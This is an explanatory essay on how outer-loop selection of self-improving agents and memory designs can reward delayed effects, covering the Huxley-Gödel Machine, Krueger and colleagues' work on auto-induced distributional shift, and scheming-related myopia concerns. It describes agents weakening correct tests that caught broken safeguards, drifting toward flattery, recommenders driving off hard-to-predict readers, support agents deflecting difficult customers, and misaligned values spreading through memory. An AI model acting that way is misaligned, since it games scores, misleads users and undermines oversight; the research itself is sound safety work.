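An outer loop decides whether to keep a variant by scoring how the agent performs with it. The *scoring horizon*, which the designer chooses, is how much later performance counts in that score. Suppose a note in an agent's memory helps only from the tenth task onward. A loop that scores the memory on one task gives the note no credit, while a loop that scores it on thirty tasks in a row can favor the note.

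### Scoring, inheritance and planning

A search loop can score every variant on immediate results and still pass its contents down for many generations. *AgentGA* (2026), for example, searches for code solutions by starting each new agent from the work of an earlier one. Each agent keeps its best-scoring experiment, and a tournament decides which lineages continue. *AgentGA* reports that the final best solutions from 16 runs had a median of 12.5 generations of inheritance. Selection on immediate results can therefore build up long chains of improvements, provided that most steps improve results soon after the agent makes them.

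The horizon is also separate from how far ahead the model plans. In Hyperagents, the meta agent that edits the program receives the number of iterations left, so it could choose a change that helps only many generations later. But the rule for choosing parents doesn't favor that change until it raises some variant's own score. Conversely, if the loop scores variants by their descendants, selection can spread rewordings that help descendants even if those rewordings were made at random.

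### From one task to many descendants

These four cases run from the shortest horizon to the longest:

| What the score covers | Example | State between tasks | Later effects that can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | The robot task in Hyperagents | Separate attempts at the same task | None beyond the attempt |
| A batch of independent tasks | Darwin Gödel Machine | Each task starts afresh | None from one task to the next |
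| A stream of tasks | FORGE | Notes carry over | Effects on later episodes and later notes |
| Descendants' results | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Tests start afresh, but descendants inherit code | Effects that reach descendants through the code |

In Hyperagents, a variant attempts the robot-walking task up to six times, and Zhang and colleagues average the scores to reduce the effect of chance. The Darwin Gödel Machine scores an agent on up to 200 programming tasks, but the agent's work on one doesn't affect the next. Scoring more tasks therefore makes the average more precise and representative but doesn't lengthen the horizon.

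In FORGE, the network-defense system, memory carries over between episodes, so a note can get credit for its effects on later episodes and later notes.

The success-story algorithm of the 1990s used an even longer stream, the learner's whole life. The learner never returned to an earlier state of the world, so all the lasting effects of a change could count when the algorithm decided whether to undo it.

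#### Evaluation on task streams

Researchers have also built streams to test agents without selecting among them. *EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) arranges 802 existing tasks into 17 streams of three to six stages. At each stage, the agent receives a larger pool of tools, written procedures or specialist helper agents, while the earlier tasks stay the same. One version starts a fresh agent at every stage. The other lets the agent carry memories, learned skills and prompts forward, and tests it on tasks it did not learn from.

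Even without carried-over memory, performance on earlier tasks fell as the pool grew. The drop was 12.1% for tools, 13.8% for procedures and 46.4% for helper agents, although everything the tasks required was still available. With memory, the gains varied between stages and types of task. Ke and colleagues point out that notes written when the agent had few tools may later steer it away from better ones. A loop that scored notes only at the first stage could keep them, whereas a score averaged over the whole stream would include the later damage.

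### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) challenges the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that an agent that is better at programming is also better at rewriting itself. Its method chooses which agent to modify next by the combined results of that agent and all its descendants.

An agent's score measures how well its current code solves tasks. Its descendants' scores also depend on how well it edits code and how easy its code is to extend. A safer file editor might solve few extra tasks now but prevent many failed edits later. A collection of special cases might raise the score now but make every later change harder. Luck also makes an agent's score a worse predictor of its descendants' scores, because they inherit only its code.

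#### Clade metaproductivity

In biology, a *clade* is an ancestor together with all its descendants, and the machine takes its name partly from the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades. Wang and colleagues define the *clade metaproductivity* (CMP) of an agent a as the expected performance of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], with the maximum over all a′ in the final clade of a.

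U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves, and E averages over the ways the rest of the search could go. This version assumes that the search can identify its best agent. The more general definition uses the performance of the agent that the final selection rule would pick from the clade.

The paper also proves that exact knowledge of CMP is enough to imitate a Gödel machine under simplified conditions. These conditions are that only the final agent's performance matters, every test starts from the same state, each self-modification uses one unit of a fixed budget, and proofs use none of it. This Gödel machine compares a parent with its newest child and keeps one of them. Every agent it can reach afterward descends from the one it keeps, so the CMP of each option equals the expected final result of choosing it. The theorem explains why CMP is a sensible target, but a real search has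 only an estimate of CMP, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

CMP also leaves out an agent's contribution to other branches. In Hyperagents, for example, a meta agent can read results from the whole archive, so results from a failed variant might help improve an unrelated lineage. Wang and colleagues define a broader measure, global metaproductivity, that includes these contributions but is harder to estimate.

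#### Estimating it and choosing parents

The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates CMP by pooling test results:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in the clade / tests run in the clade

An agent's clade includes the agent itself. The estimate is an average over the clade, while the definition concerns its best member. The machine reduces this mismatch by running more tests on promising agents, which gives them more weight in the average. Suppose a clade has one agent that passes 60% of tests and four that each pass 10%. With ten tests each, the pooled pass rate is 20%. After 50 more tests of the best agent, at the same pass rate, the pooled rate is 40%.

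The search repeats a choice between creating an agent and testing one:

1. Create a new agent if N^0.6 is at least the current number of agents, where N is the number of tests so far. Otherwise, run another test.
2. To choose a parent, draw a random number for each agent from the distribution Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F)), where S and F are the passes and failures in its clade. The agent with the highest draw edits its own code to produce a child.
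3. To choose an agent to test, make the same kind of draw from each agent's own passes and failures, and run the winner on one task.

This random drawing method is called Thompson sampling. The Beta distribution represents the estimate of a pass rate from the results so far. It is wide after only a few tests, so agents with little evidence sometimes get a high draw and another chance. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It narrows the distributions as the budget runs out, which shifts the search from exploring toward using the best options found.

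With 800 tests, the first rule allows about 55 agents, or fewer than 15 tests per agent on average. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first stage alone takes ten tests, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine can switch to another agent after a few failures.

When the search ends, the machine chooses which agent to return based on each agent's own test results. Descendants therefore influence which agents produce children but don't directly influence which agent the user receives.

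#### A small example

Suppose agents X and Y have each produced four working children, and each child has taken ten tests. X passed 10 of its own 20 tests, but its children passed 12 of 40. Y passed 8 of its own 20, and its children passed 22 of 40. The last two rows give the probability of choosing each agent if X and Y were the only candidates.

| Measure | X | Y | Favored agent |
|---|---|---|---|
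| Own pass rate | 50% | 40% | X |
| Children's pass rate | 30% | 55% | Y |
| Estimated CMP | 22/60 = 37% | 30/60 = 50% | Y |
| Chance under the Darwin Gödel Machine | 65% | 35% | X |
| Chance under the Huxley-Gödel Machine, with τ = 1 | 7% | 93% | Y |

A rule that always edits the agent with the highest score would choose X every time. Once three quarters of the budget has been used, τ is 4, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would choose Y more than 99% of the time.

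The result also depends on how many tests the parents have taken. If X and Y had each taken 200 tests with the same pass rates, their estimated CMPs would be 112/240 and 102/240, so X would score higher. They would tie at 100 tests each. Pooling therefore doesn't guarantee that the descendants' results outweigh the agent's own.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) includes a baseline called Huxley-Gödel Machine selection, but that baseline bases its random draws on each agent's own passes and failures, not its clade's, so its results don't test the value of scoring descendants. In this example, it would choose X about 73% of the time.

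#### Does the family's record predict better?

Wang and colleagues checked how well each search method's measure predicted the highest pass rate among an agent's descendants. To keep the Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimate from including the answer, they removed the agent's own results and the whole branch that contained its best descendant. These are the correlations, with and without extra weight for predictions based on more tests:

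| Measure | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, in SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Clade estimate, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent) always edits the best agent so far. An agent's own score helps predict how well its descendants will perform, but the record of its other branches is a better predictor. How much better is uncertain, especially on SWE-bench, where the unweighted correlations are fairly close.

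Some of the advantage of a clade's record over an agent's own score may come from having more data. An agent's own score is noisy when it is based on few tests, and this noise weakens its correlation with the descendants' performance even when the agent's true ability predicts that performance perfectly. Comparing the two after equal numbers of tests would show how much the descendants add beyond a larger sample.

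#### Results against the Darwin Gödel Machine

All three methods started from the same agent and were limited to 800 tests. Wang and colleagues ran 60 SWE-bench tasks with GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and Polyglot with open Qwen3 models.

| Method | SWE-bench score | CPU-hours | Polyglot score | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
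| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine leads the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench by two tasks out of 60, or about three percentage points, while the standard error of a single score is more than six. Its lead on Polyglot is about the same size. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the Huxley-Gödel Machine finds better agents.

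The saving in computer time is much larger, but it doesn't show that scoring descendants works, because the Huxley-Gödel Machine also runs edits and tests in parallel and can stop testing weak agents early. Running the same program with each agent's own score in place of the clade estimate would isolate the effect of the longer horizon.

A larger run used 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that were not in the search set, the chosen agent solved 40.1% and the starting agent solved 34.8%. This is better evidence that the whole method works, though the run was not compared with another search method.

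### How an archive can reward later payoff

The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't count descendants' scores, but its archive gives a weak variant time to produce better descendants. This allowed the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent to continue after iterations 4 and 56, when an ancestor scored below its parent.

The rule for choosing parents helps such agents. Suppose a parent solves 40% of tasks and its first working child solves 35%. The score factor is 0.269 for the parent and 0.182 for the child. The rule then halves the parent's weight to 0.134 because it has one working child, while the child's weight stays at 0.182, so the child is more likely than its parent to be edited next.

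If the child's own descendants score well, they are likely to be chosen as parents, and the code they inherited from the child spreads. Their scores don't raise the child's own selection weight, which falls with every working child it produces, regardless of their scores. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, by contrast, successful descendants raise an ancestor's chance of being edited again.

If the dips that Zhang and colleagues reported were only unlucky test results, the archive still helped by keeping good agents that scored badly by chance, but the dips would not be examples of a short-term loss that paid off later.

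### The price of a long horizon

Longer horizons add noise because more events come between a change and the result used to judge it. Suppose a loop runs 40 tests on an agent that passes about 40% of them. The standard error of the measured pass rate is 7.7 percentage points. If the loop instead divides those tests among four of the agent's children, whose true pass rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error for the average pass rate of such children is about 9.2 points. Running 400 tests reduces the first error to 2.4 points but the second only to 5.6, because the sample still contains only four children. Reducing the second error further requires more children as well as more tests.

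Zhang and colleagues limited the effect of distant events when they chose which hyperagents to transfer to math grading. They gave each agent i a *growth score*:

G(i) = average over descendants j of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^d

Here α is an agent's score and d is the number of generations between i and j. A gain one generation later counts for 60% of its size, and a gain three generations later for about 22%. The researchers considered only agents with at least three descendants. In the earlier example, X would get −0.12 and Y 0.09. Because the formula measures improvement over the ancestor, an agent with an easily fixed fault, such as a wrong output format, can get a high growth score without being good at editing.

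A search that credits candidates for their descendants' scores can also easily keep favoring an old success after its useful ideas have run out. *Organon* (2026) describes a search system whose agent changed its own selection rules. On a task called ConvDiv, the agent had ranked each candidate by the better of its own score and its best child's score. This rule kept a parent at 1.13× ahead of a candidate at 2.85× and produced the two worst results in the batch. The agent then cut the weight of children's results to 5%. This evidence comes from a single task and a crude measure.

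Judging agents by their descendants also takes more work, because the loop has to create the descendants before it can test them. Comparing X and Y by their children took eight self-modifications and 80 tests, on top of the 40 tests of X and Y. In a stream of tasks, each task has to wait for the one before it. An early mistake can also affect all the later tasks, so forty tasks in one stream provide less independent evidence than forty separate tasks. A fair comparison between two memory stores needs several complete streams for each.

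The Huxley-Gödel Machine also has no evidence about a new agent's descendants, so the agent's estimated CMP is just its own pass rate. The score therefore has a short horizon at first, and an agent that starts badly may never produce the children that would have shown its value.

Some newer systems try to avoid this wait by predicting which edits will work. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) uses a learned predictor to guide an agent's changes to itself. In the median run, new agents had an average pass rate of 29.5% over 40 generations, compared with 17.0% for Hyperagents on the same ten coding tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) examines whether agents can choose which changes to keep without running candidates on tasks. Prediction can save time and tests, but a predictor trained only on immediate scores will miss the same delayed effects as those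 scores.

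## Incentives to shape one's own future inputs

A score that covers later sessions gives an agent credit for delayed effects, including changes to the agent's own later inputs. For example, a news recommender might be scored on how accurately it predicts what people will click. It can raise its score by learning more about its readers, but also by recommending articles that drive away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

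*Auto-induced distributional shift*, the effect that makes this possible, is a change, caused by an algorithm's own behavior, in the data it receives. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named it in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A crash-prediction system built on summer data also faces new data when snow falls, but that shift is not auto-induced, because the system didn't cause the snow. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists auto-induced shift as one of two challenges that changing data pose for alignment.

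Such a shift can be the whole purpose of a system. A good collision alarm makes crashes rarer, so its warnings often turn out false. A shift could also be harmful. One model predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma, but only because doctors had been treating those patients more aggressively. If a hospital relaxed their treatment because of the prediction, more of them would come to harm. The two cases differ in whether the change serves the designer's purpose, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

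### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues use four terms for an incentive:

- An incentive for a behavior is *present* to the extent that the behavior would raise the score.
- It is *revealed* to a learner that would learn the behavior at above-chance levels, given enough capacity and training.
- It is *hidden* from a learner that would not learn the behavior even then.
- A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually performs the behavior.

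The task and the score determine whether an incentive is present, but whether it is revealed also depends on the learning algorithm. Any classifier could score higher by memorizing the answers to its final test, so that incentive is always present, and developers hide it by keeping the test away from the training program. In the news example, the incentive to drive readers away is present if some readers are harder to predict than others. It stays hidden if the algorithm's updates never reflect how its recommendations changed the audience.

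A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive. Predicting which articles will make people leave may be too hard, or changing the interests of the remaining readers may improve its performance more. This makes experiments hard to interpret, because a learner that behaves well might have had too little training.

Hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behavior. A recommender with no revealed incentive to change people's opinions may still change them, for example by showing somebody a good argument. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping opinions fixed, because that reward would also discourage good arguments. They worry that developers may not know that an incentive is present or that a detail of the algorithm is hiding it. A change to the algorithm could then reveal the incentive while the score stays the same.

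### Population-based training

Krueger and colleagues tested adding an outer loop. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) describes a method that trains many networks in parallel and periodically copies the better ones. In the version they used, each network learns by gradient descent for a fixed number of steps, called the interval. The outer loop then replaces the lowest-scoring 20% of networks with copies of the highest-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

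Population-based training uses the same kind of outer loop as a search over scaffolds, except that it copies weights. Many other methods for tuning a learning algorithm can only adjust its settings, and they get one result per training run. Population-based training selects among weights many times in a run, so it can directly preserve weights whose behavior changes the later data.

Population based training is short-sighted in some respects. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) calls it greedy and points out that it can hurt performance later in training. Good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the run, and they can produce better networks than population based training does. Effects that appear after the next comparison influence selection only if the networks that produce them survive until then.

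### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues built two environments so simple that they could be confident a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these *unit tests*, after the small checks programmers write for single pieces of code. In each test, a learner can score well in the intended way or by changing later data. It fails to the extent that it changes later data to score well.

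#### Predicting two numbers

At every step, the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, without any input to go on. Both average zero, and the loss is the squared error, so the best predictions for the current step are zero and zero. But the prediction for y₂, written ŷ₂, also controls a switch s that affects the next y₁:

y₁ ~ N(0, s·σ²) and y₂ ~ N(0, 1), where the next s is 0 if ŷ₂ > 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

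N(0, v) is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v. If ŷ₂ exceeds 0.5, the next y₁ is exactly zero and therefore easy to predict.

Predicting c for a number with mean zero and variance v gives an expected squared error of v + c². Setting ŷ₂ just above 0.5 therefore raises the current loss by about 0.25 and lowers the next one by σ², a net reduction of about 0.75 if σ is 1. Gradient descent on the current loss accounts only for the increase, because ŷ₂ doesn't affect the current y₁, so it pushes ŷ₂ toward zero.

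#### A game against one's past self

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. In each round it cooperates or defects, and it receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. An agent that always defects averages −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0.

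A single adjustable number sets the agent's probability of defecting. The agent learns by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, with a discount factor of zero, so each move is credited only with the reward from the same round. Such learners are called *myopic*.

An agent passes this test by defecting, because the test checks whether a learner designed to be myopic stays myopic. Myopia looks like a simple safeguard against auto-induced shift. Changing the data can improve only future scores, so a learner that ignores future scores has no incentive to do it.

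### Selection defeats the safeguard

The myopic learners almost always passed both tests without an outer loop, but often failed when trained with population-based training and large populations. The measure of success was the same as before, and the outer loop used only the loss or reward on the last step of each interval.

Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners in the game. Failures became more common as the population grew, because a large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, which the outer loop then copies. Shorter intervals between rounds of copying also produced more failures, because the loop had more chances to copy the winners.

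Failures occurred even with an interval of one step. At that interval, the outer loop compares learners on a single reward, so its horizon seems no longer than theirs. Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms and test each in an algorithm that lacks the other.

One explanation is that the outer loop optimizes over a longer time. With an interval of several steps, a learner that cooperates early earns a higher reward on the final step, the one that counts. The researchers tested this by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that also used REINFORCE, adjusting the agent to raise its total reward over the whole interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as this explanation predicts.

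The other mechanism is a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to start from a better position. Suppose five agents all cooperate and earn 0, and the outer loop compares them after every round. One agent switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the loop copies it over another agent. In the next round, the original defector earns −1/2 because it defected last time, while the copy earns 1/2 because the last move in the game it took over was cooperation. The loop therefore copies the newer defector over the older one. Defecting earns 1/2 only when the previous move in that game was cooperation, so both defectors earn −1/2 in the following round. The three cooperators still earn 0, so the loop copies a cooperator next.

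To isolate this mechanism, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, here from its average reward so far. There was no outer loop, and the algorithm ignored future reward. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. In practice, the agent goes through phases of mostly repeating one action, so it usually earns −1/2 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. The two averages can then stay close and keep the agent cooperating.

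This happened in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set the first round to follow cooperation. Without that setup, the agent always learned to defect. The correlation can therefore sustain cooperation by itself, but in Q-learning, cooperation needs a favorable start.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* uses these results to distinguish two meanings of "episode". A designer may call one game or one conversation an episode because it seems like a natural unit. The second meaning is the period over which training actually pushes a model to plan. This period can be longer, and finding out how long requires examining the training process closely and preferably running an experiment.

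### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called *context swapping*. It runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step, in a fixed rotation. A learner that cooperates therefore helps the next learner to arrive, one of its competitors in the outer loop. If N is larger than the interval between comparisons, no learner returns to a copy it has already influenced until after the next comparison.

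With swapping, failures in both unit tests fell to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and no Q-learning run settled into cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work in a more complicated setting, a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, one reader arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on something. Seeing the top article increases that reader type's interest in its topic. It also changes how often readers of that type return, depending on how much the article interested them. Any recommender will therefore change its audience, and the experiment measures whether an outer loop makes the change larger.

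The outer loop compared 20 small neural networks on accuracy every ten steps. The networks became accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers shifted faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. Greater accuracy could itself lead to more change, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Recommenders trained with the outer loop changed their readers more than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below 60%. This suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the opportunity to shape their audience.

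Context swapping had no significant effect on these shifts. It mainly slowed learning when there was no outer loop. The copies of the audience start out identical but develop differently, so when a recommender moves between them, what it learned about one audience is wrong for another. In the unit tests, by contrast, the best behavior is the same in every copy.

The simulation is crude, and the result requires that the initial mix of readers be fairly even and that their loyalty change faster than their interests. It supports the claim that selection can reveal the incentive in a setting richer than a unit test, but we can't use it to estimate the size of the effect in a real news feed.

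### Applying the argument to a frozen model

The same reasoning applies to an agent whose weights never change, if four premises hold.

*Notes written in one session alter later inputs and behavior.* A note changes the model's input when the scaffold puts it into a later prompt, but the model might ignore it. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang and Fernández Fisac (2026) compared six frontier models with and without memories from harmless sessions. Agents' notes from legitimate repairs of outdated software tests later led them to weaken correct tests that caught broken safeguards. Notes from conversations in which people sought emotional support made the models' later judgments of arguments and poems more flattering.

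*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) replayed the decision from which an agent had drawn each note, with and without the note in the prompt. Most notes barely changed the probabilities of the agent's choices, but a smaller group changed them substantially. That smaller group is enough for selection to act on, though many differences between memory stores will not affect the score.

*Variants differ in what they write.* In ALMA, a search over memory designs, the variants differ in the code that handles memory. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (Xiong, Hu and Clune, 2026) reports that the search produced 43 designs in 11 steps, each with its own rules for storing and retrieving experience.

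*The score covers later sessions.* ALMA first lets a design collect experience from one set of tasks, without counting success on those tasks. It then scores the design by how often the agent succeeds on other tasks when it can read what the design stored. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) states a similar objective for a frozen model that makes K attempts at a task:

J = E[ (S₍K−W+1₎ + … + S₍K₎) / W ]

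S₍k₎ is the score of attempt k, and only the last W attempts count toward J. Earlier attempts affect J only through what the agent remembers from them. An agent could fail all the earlier attempts without lowering J, provided it learned something from them that is useful in the last W attempts.

ALMA, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, favors high-scoring designs when it chooses which to develop further. Similar selection can happen within a single memory store. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) analyzes agents that save a grade with each past task and use the grades to decide which tasks to consult again. The grade then acts like a reward, even though the weights stay fixed, because it determines which experiences keep influencing the agent.

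If all four premises hold, variants whose notes raise later scores leave more descendants, so selection favors such notes. The argument doesn't depend on how the model was trained, and applies even if the developer trained it only on single sessions, with no reward for preparing for the next. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that when a model learns to predict human text, the text doesn't depend on the model's actions, so the training never teaches it to consider the consequences of those actions. This kind of short-sightedness is a property of the weights, but the outer loop selects the text and code around them. It can keep an instruction such as "record what you learned for next time" regardless of why the proposer wrote it.

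ALMA meets all four premises and had the result its designers wanted, since its best designs beat four hand-built memory systems on all four benchmarks. But because its tasks are fixed in advance, a design can change what the agent reads before a task but not which tasks arrive or how hard they are. An agent in ordinary use can change both the tasks it gets and their difficulty, because it leaves behind files, code and customers as well as notes.

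### A worked example

Suppose a search compares two variants of an agent. Variant A writes no notes and scores 0.60 per session. Variant B puts some of its effort into writing notes, which lowers its score by 0.05 in every session but raises it by 0.15 in any session where it can read them. Variant A would gain as much from reading notes, but its own store is always empty.

| How the loop scores the variants | A | B | Winner |
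|---|---|---|---|
| One session, starting with an empty store | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| Two sessions in a row | 1.20 | 1.25 | B |
| Two sessions, with the stores swapped in between | 1.35 | 1.10 | A |
| One session, with the store left over from an earlier one | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |

B scores 0.55 in the first session and 0.70 in the second. Context swapping can be applied to memory by swapping the two agents' stores after the first session. A then reads B's notes and scores 0.75 in the second session, while B gets an empty store and scores 0.55 again.

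The last row corresponds to the failures at an interval of one step. The loop scores a single session, but the store already contains B's earlier notes. To hide the incentive to invest, a developer therefore has to empty the stores before each test as well as keep the test short.

Over n sessions, A scores 0.60n and B scores 0.70n − 0.15, so B leads by 0.10n − 0.15. The lead is much easier to detect in long streams. If every session ends in success or failure and the sessions are independent, the loop must run about 1,500 two-session streams for each variant before B's lead reaches twice its standard error. With ten-session streams, about 25 for each variant are enough. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, two sessions already reveal the incentive, but a search with a small budget would often not pursue it.

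Swapping also removes the benefit of memory, along with any harmful kind of investment, because it makes A the winner. A population entirely of variant B would score 0.70 per session after the first, while a population of A would stay at 0.60.

### Objections

Krueger and colleagues' experiments copied weights, while a search over scaffolds copies text. The argument needs only heritable differences that affect later scores, and text can carry those. In one respect, a frozen model may even make the effect easier to produce. In the unit tests, gradient descent pulled each learner back toward short-sighted behavior between rounds of copying, and large populations still often failed the tests. Gradient descent does not update a frozen model, so that pull is absent, although a proposer that keeps deleting notes could create a similar one.

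*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares weight training, selection among sampled outputs, and prompt optimization. One instruction in a prompt can shift many outputs together, which makes both useful rules and systematic shortcuts easier to find. Weight training can change behavior in many more ways but may need a lot of feedback to find a particular one. The paper concludes that these differences in how the search proceeds do not rank the methods by safety. Selecting text rather than weights is therefore not much reassurance.

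A more serious difficulty is that these searches run for few generations. The game produced clear failures only with large populations and frequent copying, whereas ALMA took 11 steps and a typical Meta-Harness run lasts 20 rounds. Improvements may not accumulate even over those few rounds. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a small model that rewrote its own classification prompts made between 90% and 112% of its final gain in the first generation. Only 7% of later rewrites on one dataset and 20% on the other beat the current prompt. Carlsmith also thinks outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, depending on the details.

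This is a good reason to doubt that current searches build subtle strategies from many small steps, but it is a weaker reason when one edit can supply the whole strategy. A proposer that reads logs can add a notebook to an agent in a single round, as some hyperagents did without being told to. The loop then needs only enough test sessions to show that the notebook helps. In the example, 25 streams of ten sessions would be enough.

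Even so, useful notes are usually what the designers want, as they were with ALMA. But other ways of making later sessions go well raise the score too. For example, a customer-support agent might be scored on the share of requests it resolves. Variant C keeps no notes but has an instruction to send people with complicated problems to a telephone line. Some of these people would have accepted a partial answer, so C loses 0.05 per session. The people it sends away also stop writing in, so later requests are easier and C gains 0.15 from the second session onward. C's score is the same as B's, and selection favors both equally over A.

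Swapping memory stores would not remove C's advantage, because the effect is on the customers. The developer would have to swap groups of customers between agents, and could then face the same problem as in the news simulation if the groups had come to differ. Reading the scaffold would help more, since the instruction is written there in plain language. But sending complicated cases to a telephone line is ordinary business advice, so a reader would see the problem only if they knew how the instruction affects later requests.

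Finally, selection for an effect does not show that the model aims at it. The learner in the prediction test consisted of two numbers and the agent in the game of only one, so neither could have represented a future reward or aimed at one. The customers in the example would be served just as badly whether the instruction came from a plan or from a chance edit. But the difference matters if the developer deletes the instruction. A selected instruction has no effect once it is gone, whereas a model that aimed to receive easier requests could find new ways to get them.

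Current models often fail to pursue delayed rewards without help. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), models bought produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning began a new conversation, with only a notebook carried over, and models were scored on how much the value of the business had changed by the end. If a model failed to deliver an order in full, some customers ordered less later. When stock ran out, the sales records didn't show what people would have bought.

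Only three of 16 frontier models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule that kept no notes. Bansal and colleagues examined nine of the models in 323 runs in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 runs, the model wrote that its own short deliveries had caused customers' orders to fall. It also protected all its customers within three days of writing this in only 12 of those runs. Some models had protected most deliveries from early on and had little left to change, so these counts don't measure everything the models understood. Still, a frozen model can have an incentive, describe the cause correctly in its notes and not act in time. An outer loop could favor a scaffold that turned such notes into actions, even if the model would not have acted unaided.

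Aims could also spread through memory without any outside score. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* considers an AI system that only occasionally acts on some long-term goal. In one of those sessions, it might write a note that leads later sessions to share the goal. Such notes could become more common because they lead later sessions to write more like them. Redwood Research calls this risk speculative and knows of no clear example. It adds that developers would find the problem hard to reproduce before release, since a test can't easily imitate a memory store shaped by a long history of notes influencing other notes. It suggests precautions that include keeping several separate stores, erasing them periodically, and using a monitor that has no access to them. Like context swapping, the first two limit how far a note's influence can reach,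 but they also sacrifice some useful memory.

### Evidence from language-model agents

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the argument on scaffolds around a frozen language model. Such a test would have to show that the outer loop selects scaffolds that change the agent's later inputs even though this lowers its present performance, and that the same search does not do so when it scores performance over a shorter period.

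The closest experiment trained a model's weights. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a small language model up to three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection, which it could read during the next one. In their method, LaMer, the reward for an action included the rewards of later attempts, each discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt. The reward for a reflection came from the attempt that followed it. The comparison here is with GiGPO, the strongest method in their tests that treated every attempt separately. The figures are the percentages of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts:

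| Task | Training | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | Separate attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Separate attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | Separate attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as in variant B. Jiang and colleagues wanted this result, because exploring the task in an early attempt can make later ones more successful. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the longer horizon. Only LaMer's training gave the model practice in writing and using reflections, which could explain part of the later gain. LaMer also used gradients, so the result shows that training on a longer-horizon score can teach a language model to give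 up some early performance to improve its own later inputs, but not that selection among scaffolds would have the same effect.

A direct test would need tasks in which an agent's earlier work affects what it faces later. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) argues that existing evaluations of self-improving agents don't fully capture this, and provides streams of interdependent tasks. The produce-buying simulation also has this structure. Researchers could run three searches from the same scaffold, with the same frozen model, proposer and number of test sessions. The first would score single sessions with an empty store, the second would score whole streams, and the third would score whole streams but swap the stores and environments between variants. The tasks should offer both a useful and a harmful way to make later sessions easier, because a search that only learned to take good notes wouldn't test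 the main worry.

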